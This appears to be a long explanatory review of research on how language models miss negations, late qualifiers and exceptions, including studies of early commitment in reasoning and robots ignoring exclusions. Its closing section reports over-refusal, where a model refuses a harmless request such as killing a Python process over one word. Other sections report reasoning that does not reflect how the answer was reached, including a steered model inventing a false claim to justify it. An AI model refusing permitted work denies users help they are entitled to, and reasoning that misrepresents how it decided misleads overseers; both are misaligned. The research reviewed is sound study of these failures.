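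The loss from putting the passage last seems to come from processing text in one direction rather than from attention in particular. The Flan-T5 models, which process the prompt in both directions before they answer, lost only 2.3 points. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that can use context from both directions within a block of text, lost almost nothing. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text strictly from left to right but without attention, lost 18.5 points.

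The loss also depended on which option was correct. It was 22.4 points when the answer was option A and 9.9 when it was option D, the closest to the passage. One-way reading alone predicts the same loss for all four, since the passage comes after every option. Either distance from the passage matters too, or models that can't use the passage tend to guess D.

These results favour the explanation that models read too early over the explanation that they forget. However, the answer options don't present a misleading first reading. The models also had to choose a letter immediately, and reasoning step by step halved the gap.

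### Repeating part of the prompt

Repeating a whole prompt doubles what the model has to store. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeats only the tokens likely to be hardest for the model to predict, usually 15% of the prompt. A small added network selects these tokens, and the method appends them after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens". The researchers also tested a version of full repetition that deletes the first copy's states once the model has read both copies.

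| Prompt | Average of seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU, Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU, Llama 3.2-3B | MMLU, Gemma 4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given once | 66.9% | 62.5% | 54.1% | 74.0% |
| Given twice | 68.5% | 60.3% | 54.8% | 72.9% |
| Given twice, first copy's states deleted | 64.4% | 60.3% | 53.2% | 74.5% |
| Given once, then selected tokens | 68.3% | 63.2% | 54.3% | 75.8% |

Full repetition lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in two of the three models, so it helps less consistently than the earlier results suggest. Repeating only selected tokens gave almost the same average gain as full repetition and didn't lower MMLU accuracy in any model.

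Deleting the first copy bears more directly on early commitment. If the incomplete reading in that copy mainly misled the model, the model should do better without it. Instead, the average score was about four points lower than with full repetition, and lower than with a single copy. This is evidence against early states doing more harm than good in general. It is weaker evidence about qualifiers, because few of these questions contain a first reading that the rest of the prompt rules out. Deletion may also do separate damage, since models often direct a lot of attention to the first tokens of any text.

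Selective repetition can fail for qualifiers because a "not" repeated on its own doesn't show what it negates. The method may also not select the word at all, because it is so common and predictable. Widjaja and colleagues found that isolated tokens can lose the context that gives them meaning. For Llama 3.2-3B on one set of science questions, completing any split words and adding a neighbouring word on each side raised accuracy from 61.5% to 66.0%. For the merger email, repeating the whole clause would be safer than repeating only "unless".

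Repeating a single word many times can backfire. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) put up to 30 copies of a noun before a new sentence and measured how likely the model was to use the noun there. In 12 of 13 models, the average probability peaked before 30 copies and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it dropped from 22% after three copies to 6.5% after 30. Wang tested nouns rather than negations, and 30 copies of one word are very different from two copies of a prompt, but the result gives no support to writing "never, never, never" for emphasis.

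### Telling the model to watch for negation

Another possible remedy is to warn the model. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) asked models whether each of about 90,000 sentences was true or false. The sentences came from a dataset in which roughly two thirds contain a negation. One warning told the models to "pay attention to any negation" and gave "not", "no" and "never" as examples. Another also mentioned distractors, which are words that make a sentence nonsensical. Two other prompts told the model that it was an expert in negation.

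The warnings had little effect on overall accuracy. The largest improvement was 3.2 percentage points, from 57.8% to 60.9%, in a 2-billion-parameter IBM Granite model. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 66.9% to 68.6% with the warning about distractors and fell slightly with the other warning. The expert prompts lowered its accuracy by more than two points.

Barreto and Jana also report that the Granite model's score on sentences that combine negation with distractors rose 25 points, from 7% to 32%, which is still worse than guessing between "true" and "false". A model that scores 7% on a two-way choice is almost always giving the same wrong answer, so anything that makes it give the other answer more often will raise its score. The same warning raised Qwen1.5-1.8B's score on these sentences from 4% to 17% but lowered its overall accuracy from 53.6% to 50.0%. The warning may therefore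 have changed which answer the model preferred without improving its reading.

More attention to the negation did not guarantee a better answer either. When the prompt included the warning that listed negative words, Qwen2.5-14B's attention to the last negation rose by about a third, but its accuracy fell by 0.6 points. This matches the evidence from models' internals that they often register a "not" and still answer wrongly.

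Barreto and Jana also tested the effect of order by swapping the warning and the question "Is the following statement True or False?" while leaving the statement itself unchanged. Four of the six models scored about 50% in both orders, roughly what guessing would give, so their scores reveal little about the effect of order. With the warning first, Qwen1.5-1.8B did 2.4 points worse and Qwen1.5-7B did 2.2 points better. These results, all from older open models, don't support a general rule about where to put a warning, and the experiment didn't test where to put a negation.

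### Requirements that arrive over several messages

In a conversation, a qualifier can come so late that the model has already answered. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured the effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One maths problem begins by asking how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Before the last message, the right answer is three hours. Melting removes eight snowballs an hour, which raises the answer to five.

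The researchers took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when the pieces arrived separately than with the original instruction. When all the pieces were listed in a single prompt, they kept 95% of their original score, so the splitting had lost little information.

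The models became much less consistent. The gap between a model's better and worse attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, but its score on good attempts fell by only 16%. The models could often still do the task, but some conversations went wrong and didn't recover. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause the problem.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to early assumptions. A model fills in missing details, proposes a complete solution, and then relies on that solution when new requirements arrive. On the coding and maths tasks, models scored 30.9% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when they waited until the last fifth. The two scores come from different conversations, so those with early answers may also have been harder. Even the correct programs were 27% longer after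 a conversation than after a single prompt, which suggests that the models added to old drafts instead of starting again.

In two further formats, the user repeated the requirements, either by restating all of them in a final message or by restating all the earlier ones in every message. The table gives average scores on the coding, database, maths and software-command tasks.

| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
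|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces listed in one prompt | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, then all of them in a final message | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Every message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |

In the fourth row, the final message restates every requirement right before the model answers, yet GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list on its own. Forgetting can't easily explain this gap. One-way reading can't explain it either, because the states for the restated list can include everything that came before. Something earlier in the conversation must have still affected the answer, most likely the model's own attempts.

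A translation task supports this. Each message added two more sentences of a document to translate, and neither of the two models tested lost accuracy. New sentences leave the earlier translations valid, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Many messages alone therefore aren't enough to cause the loss, although the score used for translation can miss errors that span sentences.

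### Early assumptions or a misunderstanding?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the loss to the model treating silence as approval when the simulated user supplies the next requirement without objecting to a wrong assumption. They regard a provisional early answer as reasonable, since users usually want one.

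They repeated four of the tasks with newer models and revealed the pieces of each instruction in a logical order, because a random order might have confused the models. GPT-5.2's average score still fell from about 91% with complete instructions to 48.5% when the instructions were split across messages. When a second model first rewrote the conversation as a single clear request, the score rose to 72.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier messages raised it only to 56.5%, which is further evidence against forgetting as the explanation.

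However, the success of rewriting doesn't show that misunderstanding is the cause, because the rewriter was told to use only what the user had said and ignore the assistant's replies. The rewritten request was therefore clearer, but also free of the early answers that Laban and colleagues blame. Liu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't solve the problem, because users leave out information the model needs. That may be true of real users, but in this benchmark the conversation contains all the information the model needs by the last message.

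Training can remove most of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a multi-message conversation as they would to the complete request. The models then reached 92 to 100% of their single-prompt performance. These were ordinary models, from families such as Llama and Qwen, in which early states can't include information from later messages. One-way reading therefore doesn't make the loss inevitable, since a model can learn to give later requirements enough weight.

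Without such training, newer models have improved only modestly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the study with models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

Models may also acknowledge a new requirement without acting on it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledge a correction with how often they change their work. The gap was small overall and clearest in coding, where an early assumption can become part of a program's structure. Gemini 2.5 Flash revised its work slightly more often than it acknowledged the correction. In a Scale Labs benchmark of long conversations, models averaged about 38.5 on editing their own earlier responses. Every top-ten model scored above 38.5 on each of the other three skills,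 which included recalling information.

### Does an early or a late requirement fare better?

If models give the latest words the most weight, a tendency called recency, they should follow the last requirement best. The summarising task, in which documents arrived over eight messages, gives some support for this. In the final summaries, 20% of citations were to documents from the last message and 8% to those from each of the second and third. Documents from the first message were also cited more often than those in the middle. This suggests that a qualifier in the middle of a long conversation is the most likely to be ignored, but models may treat rules differently from source material.

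Recency can't explain the main results, though. Ok and Lee's models made almost no use of a passage that came last, and Laban and colleagues' models failed to adapt their solutions to the latest requirements.

The single-prompt lists come closer to testing the order of an instruction. In the snowball problem, the original text puts the question last, while the list puts it first and the melting at the end. GPT-4o scored 93.8% on the maths problems with the original texts, 91.9% with the lists and 67.9% with separate messages. The lists and the conversations both put the question before the conditions, yet the lists lower the score by only about two points. Laban and colleagues had excluded instructions that scored much lower as lists, or as shuffled lists, so their data probably understate the effect of order. But this screening can't explain the further 24-point drop when the same pieces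 arrive one at a time.

These results support early commitment over forgetting, but they suggest a different kind of commitment from the one in the merger example. Reading an order before its condition seems to do limited harm if the model sees both before it responds. The harm is much greater once the model has given an answer. To confirm this, researchers could keep the user's messages and delete only the model's replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets up this comparison for 48 maths problems.

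None of these experiments moves an "unless" clause within an instruction or records which of many written constraints a model drops. To test the effect of position, researchers would put the same clause at the beginning, middle and end of a prompt, keep its distance from the command it qualifies constant in some versions, and rotate the other constraints around it. Otherwise, if a model followed the clause more often at the beginning, the reason could be that it read the clause before the command or that models favour the beginning of a prompt.

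Advice about when to state a condition has better support. A user who remembers the merger only after the model has drafted the email can add the condition in the next message, but the unconditional draft stays in the conversation. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to gather all the requirements into one list, then pasting that list into a new conversation. The new conversation matters because GPT-4o recovered only about half of its lost performance when it received the full list in the old one.

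## Does the model settle on an answer before it reasons?

Models often stick with an answer they gave earlier in a conversation, and the same could happen within a single reply. If a model opens with "Sending it now", or is already so likely to send the merger email that nothing it writes afterwards changes the outcome, any reasoning about the "unless" clause comes too late.

Written reasoning should prevent this. If a model writes "the summary mentions the merger" before deciding, that fact is in its context when it decides. Whether this works depends on when the answer becomes fixed. Researchers estimate that moment by interrupting a reply to see which answer the model would give, looking for the answer in its internal states, or running the model several times to see how soon the runs converge.

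### Interrupting the reply

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B-Instruct through short calculations. In the main task, the model decided whether the sum of four numbers was even by filling in five lines: two partial sums, the total, "parity = even or odd", and a verdict. At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated

δ = log P("Verdict: yes") − log P("Verdict: no").

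The commitment point is the point after which the model's preference no longer switches, and it requires a margin of at least 2 (a probability of about 88%). The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment point and the stated answer.

| Question | Answer appears at token | Average lead | Average lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, worded differently | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
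| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

Zhang and colleagues also found leads in two Qwen2.5 models and GLM-4-9B. But a lead doesn't mean the model settled on an answer before reasoning. In the even-or-odd task, the model writes "parity = even" just before the verdict, so a lead of three or four tokens may only mean that the parity line had already determined the verdict.

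In a more informative test, they recorded the model's preferred answer as soon as the preference had been strong and steady for three tokens, which happened almost at the start of the reply. On the even-or-odd questions, this early preference matched the eventual answer only about 52% of the time, so the model must have found its answer while writing. When the model compared two sums, the preference matched in 95% of cases, perhaps because a model can often tell immediately which sum is larger. In eight of the ten comparisons that the model got wrong, it had committed to the wrong answer before stating it.

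Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied three models that reason at length before answering. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. Depending on the task, the boundary came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. When they altered a fifth of the numbers GPT-OSS-20B wrote before the boundary, its answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they made the same alterations after it.

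After the boundary, the models often questioned and rechecked their answers, with almost no effect. This is partly true by definition, since a check that changed the answer would probably have been counted as the boundary. The study also can't show whether models commit to an answer before reasoning, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Still, the results suggest that a model may mention a qualifier too late for it to matter, even in a long chain of reasoning that looks careful.

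### Looking for the answer in internal states

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer could be predicted before it wrote anything. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no questions and asked them to think step by step. At the last token of the prompt, they checked whether the model's internal state was closer to the states that had preceded "yes" answers on other questions or to those that had preceded "no" answers. They scored this method by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

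The method scored at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning improved accuracy most on that task, so the models were probably working out many of those answers as they wrote.

A predictable answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with a version that contained a misleading mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers. The researchers could also flip answers by pushing a model's internal states towards "yes" or "no". In one case, the model's reasoning then supported the new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the researchers applied this push at every token of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the state before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

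Difficulty also mattered in the much larger models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied in *Reasoning Theater*. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the models' states long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard science questions, the models seemed to reason their way to an answer. An instruction to email a summary looks easy, so a model may settle on an answer early, but these experiments included no such instructions.

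### Extended thinking and the car wash

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B the car-wash question 210 times, with the car wash 100 metres away. Jo used five system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and tested each with and without extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. The model recommended walking in 194 runs, driving in 10 and neither in six. With extended thinking, it still recommended walking in 85 to 100% of sampled runs, depending on the system prompt. Nine of the ten runs that correctly recommended driving used extended thinking, so it may occasionally help.

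Jo almost reached the opposite conclusion. In the first version of the experiment, thinking seemed to reduce the error to between 45 and 95%, depending on the prompt. But the model was limited to 1,024 tokens, and in 31 runs it ran out before answering. The apparent benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

A model that reasons and still answers wrongly may have made the error during the reasoning. In one run, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort, and mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash without pursuing the possibility. It may not have settled on an answer beforehand, and may have erred because it never inferred that the car had to be at the car wash.

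To look for an earlier commitment, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Jo gave the oracle states from just before the recommendation in 22 runs and asked, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 (68%), compared with 17% for states from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic.

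Jo calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six runs in which the model went on to say "drive", so its answer didn't track the model's decision. Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking by default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides this. The oracle may instead have picked up the topic of a short trip, which the unrelated prompts lacked. At the start of the reply, before any reasoning, the oracle answered "walk" for only six of the 16 runs that ended with "walk". Its answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Given states that included the written recommendation, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs with the question above, but in only two when Jo asked, "What answer is this model going to give?"

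### Why one format both helps and fails

Jo's two earlier studies tested a format called STAR, which tells the model to set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. The Qwen3-8B experiment reused system prompts from the first study, so the results can be compared. The "user profile" in the table mentions that the car is parked in the driveway.

| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 says "drive" | Qwen3-8B says "walk", thinking off | Qwen3-8B says "walk", thinking on |
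|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Expert adviser role | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Role and STAR | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Role and user profile | 30% | 100% | 85% |
| Full prompt | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Jo tested Sonnet 4.5 with a role and the STAR format. In all 17 correct replies, the Task line was mainly about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it was about the person. The format seems to help by making the model write down the deciding fact before it chooses an answer in the Action line.

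For Qwen3-8B, Jo suggests that the Action line instead commits the model to an early answer. But Sonnet 4.5 filled in the same line and usually got it right, so the line alone can't be enough to cause the error. Qwen3-8B may have written Task lines about the person, which would lead naturally to "walk", but Jo doesn't report how often it did. The evidence that STAR made Qwen3-8B worse is weak, since the difference from using no system prompt was three runs out of 20 in each mode.

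The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking. The ten-line prompt with STAR produced the correct answer in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a repeat. Jo then tested the same format inside a job-interview coaching product's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

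Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which could make the model answer before reasoning. In a separate trial, the model committed early in its answer, opening with "Short answer: Walk". It then worked through STAR, wrote that the car had to be there, and corrected its recommendation to driving.

Answer order alone doesn't explain the counted runs well. If the model had merely answered too soon, the STAR lines that followed should often have mentioned that the car had to be there, as they did in that reply, but none of the 20 replies with the first profile mentioned it. The model was instructed in the product's prompt to answer as a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, so it may have had little room or reason to work through the steps. The opening "walk" may also have influenced the rest of the reply.

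The study also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so part of the 100% may come from a better model rather than the format. To isolate the cause, researchers could add only "give your answer first" to the ten-line prompt and, separately, remove the word limit from the long prompt.

For the merger email, the equivalent of a good Task line would be to have the model answer "Does the summary mention the merger?" before it decides whether to send anything. A general explanation of the decision might not have the same effect, because it could leave out the condition.

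### Agents that settle early

An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can settle on a plan without stating any answer. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for this by running an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to research. After the fourth step, they compared the model's final-token states across the runs. For each question, they calculated

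similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j,

where hᵢ is the state in run i and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Questions with more similar states at step four also had runs of more similar length (r = −0.35 between similarity and variation in the number of steps).

Mehta and Datta stress that this measures "settling, not failure". An agent that correctly holds the email back after finding the merger in the summary has also settled. They call a commitment premature only if it prevents a useful revision, and they never observed an agent reject evidence that should have changed its answer. Similarity also didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance.

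Much of the similarity came from the text the agents had read. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better (r = −0.63), and the link with internal states disappeared once the researchers accounted for this overlap. There was also no link on the harder half of the questions.

They then told the agent at step three to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but not reliably less than with no added instruction. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction to commit, 90.2% with the neutral one and 92.3% with neither. Making the agent settle earlier therefore had no clear effect on accuracy, but these questions contained no late exception that a settled agent would miss. A better test would have an agent plan the email before seeing the paragraph about the merger.

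### Can reasoning recover a missed exception?

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, a translation study from November 2026. Each prompt included a rule giving a word an unusual meaning and one of five instructions. One of these, used in a fifth of the prompts, told the model to ignore the rule. GPT-5.5 wrongly used the supplied meaning in 29% of those cases without reasoning, but never with medium reasoning effort. With reasoning, it still used the supplied meaning more than 99% of the time under the other four instructions, so reasoning hadn't simply made it ignore rules more often.

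Reasoning had a very different effect on two smaller models. Across all the prompts, it raised Qwen3-8B's use of the supplied meaning from 57% to 98.6%, and Qwen3-32B's from 88% to 99.6%. Even if every exception was a prompt that said to ignore the rule, the models disregarded that instruction and applied the rule in at least 93% and 97% of those prompts, respectively.

The evidence is much thinner for nested exceptions. Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 new insurance scenarios, and GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. At low reasoning effort it got all 20. In the scenario it had missed, a clause restoring cover for large projects seemed to apply, but an earlier condition had already ruled the claim out. One scenario can't establish a benefit, especially as an earlier version of the paper reported that low effort made GPT-5.4 worse. Simpson and colleagues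 withdrew that result when they couldn't reproduce it.

Telling a model what to look for can also make it less accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a prompt aimed at its tendency to overlook exemptions, its wrongful rejections on the invented spacecraft statute fell from seven to four, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

Reasoning may also make models less likely to treat odd wording as a mistake. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) tested how models apply grading schemes with gaps and overlaps, which a reader might silently repair. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was told to read the schemes literally, reasoning reduced these repairs on 23 of 40 items and increased them on one. With thinking on, Claude Haiku 4.5 still repaired most of the gaps. Reasoning might therefore help if some models ignore an odd "not" because they take it for a mistake, though the study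 didn't test negations.

Thinking mostly changes which ordinary explicit constraints a model breaks. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on 541 prompts with constraints such as "no commas" or an exact word count. With thinking on, the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10 to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for constraints that involved counting or organising the whole reply, and fell by 8.5 points for those that depended on exact local wording or punctuation. Longer replies, which offer more chances to slip, accounted for most of that loss. Senthil Kumar chose these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same contrast appeared in four Hunyuan models.

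The models didn't always follow a constraint they had considered. For constraints on counting and organisation, how closely the reasoning engaged with the constraint had almost no correlation with whether the reply obeyed it (r ≈ 0.02). Engagement was usually closest in the first third of the reasoning, so these failures don't seem to come from the model noticing the constraint too late.

Researchers could test the timing directly by combining this approach with forced answers. They would find the sentence where the reasoning first mentions "unless it mentions the merger", then force a decision just before and just after it. If the model already strongly favours sending the email before that sentence and its preference barely changes afterwards, it settled too early. If the sentence shifts the model towards holding the email back but the model later sends it anyway, early commitment isn't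 the cause.

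## What happens when the missed words are prohibitions, warnings or safety context?

Most of the tests so far used trivia, sums and short errands, where missing a "not" does little harm beyond producing a wrong answer. Prohibitions and safety warnings depend on the same small words. Elkins and Chun (2026) tested how 16 models respond to "should not" in 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob.

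Each model read the story and a one-sentence proposal, then had to answer "agree" or "disagree" before giving a short explanation. It answered 30 times for every dilemma and wording. Elkins and Chun counted an answer as endorsing the robbery if it agreed with a proposal to rob the store or disagreed with a proposal not to. The table averages the results across all 14 dilemmas and uses the robbery as its example of the wording.

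| Proposal | Answer that counts as endorsement | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store…" | Agree | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| "They should not rob the store…" | Disagree | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store…" | Agree | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store…" | Disagree | 100% | 57% | 44% |

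*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites the 77% and 100% as the rates at which open models endorse prohibited actions. That overstates the result, because nobody had prohibited the models from doing anything. They gave opinions on what someone else should do, and Elkins and Chun say that they did not test obedience to instructions. The last proposal also changes more than the "not", so a model's disagreement with it may simply reflect a preference for saving the daughter.

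The 77% is also less alarming than it sounds, because the open models disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time and with "should" 76% of the time. If they missed the "not", they were rejecting the robbery in both cases, and the scoring counted their disagreement with "should not" as an endorsement.

Two people checked 198 of the answers, reading the explanations as well as the decisions. Of the 102 answers that the scoring had counted as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of those the explanation opposed the action. After weighting the sample to represent all the models, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine support was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". Most of the apparent support for forbidden actions therefore comes from the scoring. The models were still inconsistent, however, as the decision and the explanation contradicted each other in about a third of the checked answers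 from open models.

### Could a habit of agreeing or disagreeing produce this?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read. To see whether models do the same, let p₀ be how often a model agrees with "should" and p₁ how often it agrees with "should not". A consistent model that always takes a side satisfies

p₀ + p₁ = 1.

A habit of agreeing would push the sum above 1, but for the open models it was 0.24 + 0.23 = 0.47, so that can't be the explanation. The models could have a habit of disagreeing, or they could disapprove of most of the actions and fail to read the "not". The sum was about 0.91 for the US models and 1.16 for the Chinese ones, much closer to the 1 that consistent answers would give.

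The robbery dilemma fits neither explanation neatly. The open models agreed with "should rob" 52% of the time and disagreed with "should not rob" every time. Had they skipped the "not", they would have agreed with both about equally often. The "not" therefore affected their answers, perhaps because models associate negative wording with a negative reply. In another dilemma, about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the open models always agreed with "should fire" and disagreed with "should not fire", which is consistent because both answers endorse the shot. Elkins and Chun say the models ignored the negation there, but models that ignored it would have given the same answer to both proposals.

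Other studies suggest that a habit of disagreeing is plausible. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to classify passages from legal documents. In English, the models rejected the first of two labels 31 to 203% more often when asked a yes-or-no question about it than when asked to choose between the two. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" regardless of what it means, but the counts fit a habit of rejecting statements at least as well. After "Do you disagree that…?", a model has to answer "no" to accept the statement, and all five did so less often than they had chosen the matching label. However, the two-label question always listed that label first, which may have led the models to choose it more often.

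Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a similar tendency in how models respond to moral dilemmas. Unlike people, every model they tested except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change a model's decision about the same action. 404 Media reports that the researchers suspect companies introduce or strengthen this tendency when they train models to behave well.

Rewording the statement without a negation could show whether models missed the "not" or have a habit of disagreeing. "They should leave the store alone" means much the same as "They should not rob the store." Models that had only missed the "not" would agree with the reworded statement, while models in the habit of disagreeing would reject it too.

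Elkins and Chun also made the models decide before explaining, which forces a commitment early in the answer. Thinking first seems to help. Endorsement swung by an average of 47 percentage points across the four wordings for Grok 4.1 without reasoning, and by 20 for the version that reasons. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and reasoning could reduce a habit of disagreeing as well as a misreading.

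### Warnings in the training text

A warning can also fail during training. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-397B on documents that repeatedly labeled a claim as false. The model's measured belief in the claim rose from 2.5% to 88.6%.

Training can produce the same result as skipping the word "false", even in a model that reads every warning correctly. Suppose a document reads "The following story is false. The mayor resigned in March." Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts each word of the document better. When the model predicts "resigned", the warning is in its context, and its states may represent the warning accurately. The adjustment can still make "the mayor resigned" more likely in general.

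When someone later asks whether the mayor resigned, the context contains neither the document nor its warning, and the model has only what training left in its parameters. Shallow early commitment concerns the states a model computes while it reads a prompt, so this kind of failure is not evidence for it. To test whether a model reads such warnings, researchers have to put the documents in the prompt of a model that hasn't been trained on them.

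Training on false claims could still affect how a model follows instructions, though less directly. If the training leaves the model with a strong belief, that belief becomes its default answer, which a "not" in a later prompt would have to override.

### Robots that are told what not to take

A robot that misses an exception in a command can physically do what it was told not to do. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written command into robot arm movements. In one of their examples, a robot told "Give me a tool, except the knife" may hand over the knife.

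Li and colleagues built a simulated test with ten scenarios and gave each robot matching commands with and without a negation. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the task and respected the exclusion. All three models had learned their tasks from affirmative commands alone. π0.5 did best with affirmative commands, succeeding in 92.8% of attempts, but it succeeded in only 2.6% with negated ones. The other two, π0 and GR00T, succeeded in 15.4% and 1.1% of attempts with negated commands. The researchers then tried π0.5 on a real arm doing household tasks, with 50 attempts at each kind of command.

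| Task on the real arm | Affirmative command | Negated command | Negated command after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 46 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Laundry | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Storage | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Cooking | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Dining | 43 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 37 of 50 |

These failures are too consistent to be explained by early commitment in reading the text. If the command is "place any food except the chips on the plate" and the table holds a hamburger, fries and chips, a robot that acted on "place any food" and ignored the rest would choose an allowed item two times out of three, unless it was biased toward one item. In the simulated scenarios that excluded an object, π0.5 succeeded only 3.5% of the time. The success rates don't show how often it failed by picking up the forbidden object, but poor motor control isn't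 the main cause, because the robot rarely failed at the same tasks with affirmative commands.

A likelier cause is that the robot reaches for whatever object the command names. In its training, a named object was always the one to pick up, and "chips" is the only specific food in the command. Including the exception is then worse than leaving it out, because it directs the robot to the item it should avoid. Language models sometimes have a milder form of this problem, when prohibiting a word makes them more likely to produce it.

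Li and colleagues also traced how the command affects the arm's movements. Little changed when they blocked the movement-generating part of the model from accessing the words directly. When they blocked the image states from accessing the words, the model could no longer distinguish an allowed command from a forbidden one. The words therefore act mainly by changing how the model represents the scene. Correcting only the states of the command raised success with negated commands to 21.4%, so a model can represent the words of an exclusion better and still reach for the wrong object. Carrying the correction over to the image states raised success to 88.5%.

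The extra training in the table used no demonstrations of negated commands. Li and colleagues paired each negated command with an affirmative one that satisfied it, such as placing the hamburger, and taught the model to process the two alike. In simulation, this worked about as well as training on demonstrations of negated commands (88.5% against 88.6%). However, the method adapts the model to a chosen list of negated commands, so the result doesn't show that the robot would respect an exclusion that wasn't on the list. Having a small vision-language model rewrite each command without the negation worked less well. It raised π0.5 to 55.7% on negated commands but lowered it to 71.6% on affirmative ones.

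### Refusing because of one word

The reverse error is refusing a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the rest of the sentence shows that "kill" means stopping a program. A model that refuses has given "kill" too much weight relative to its context.

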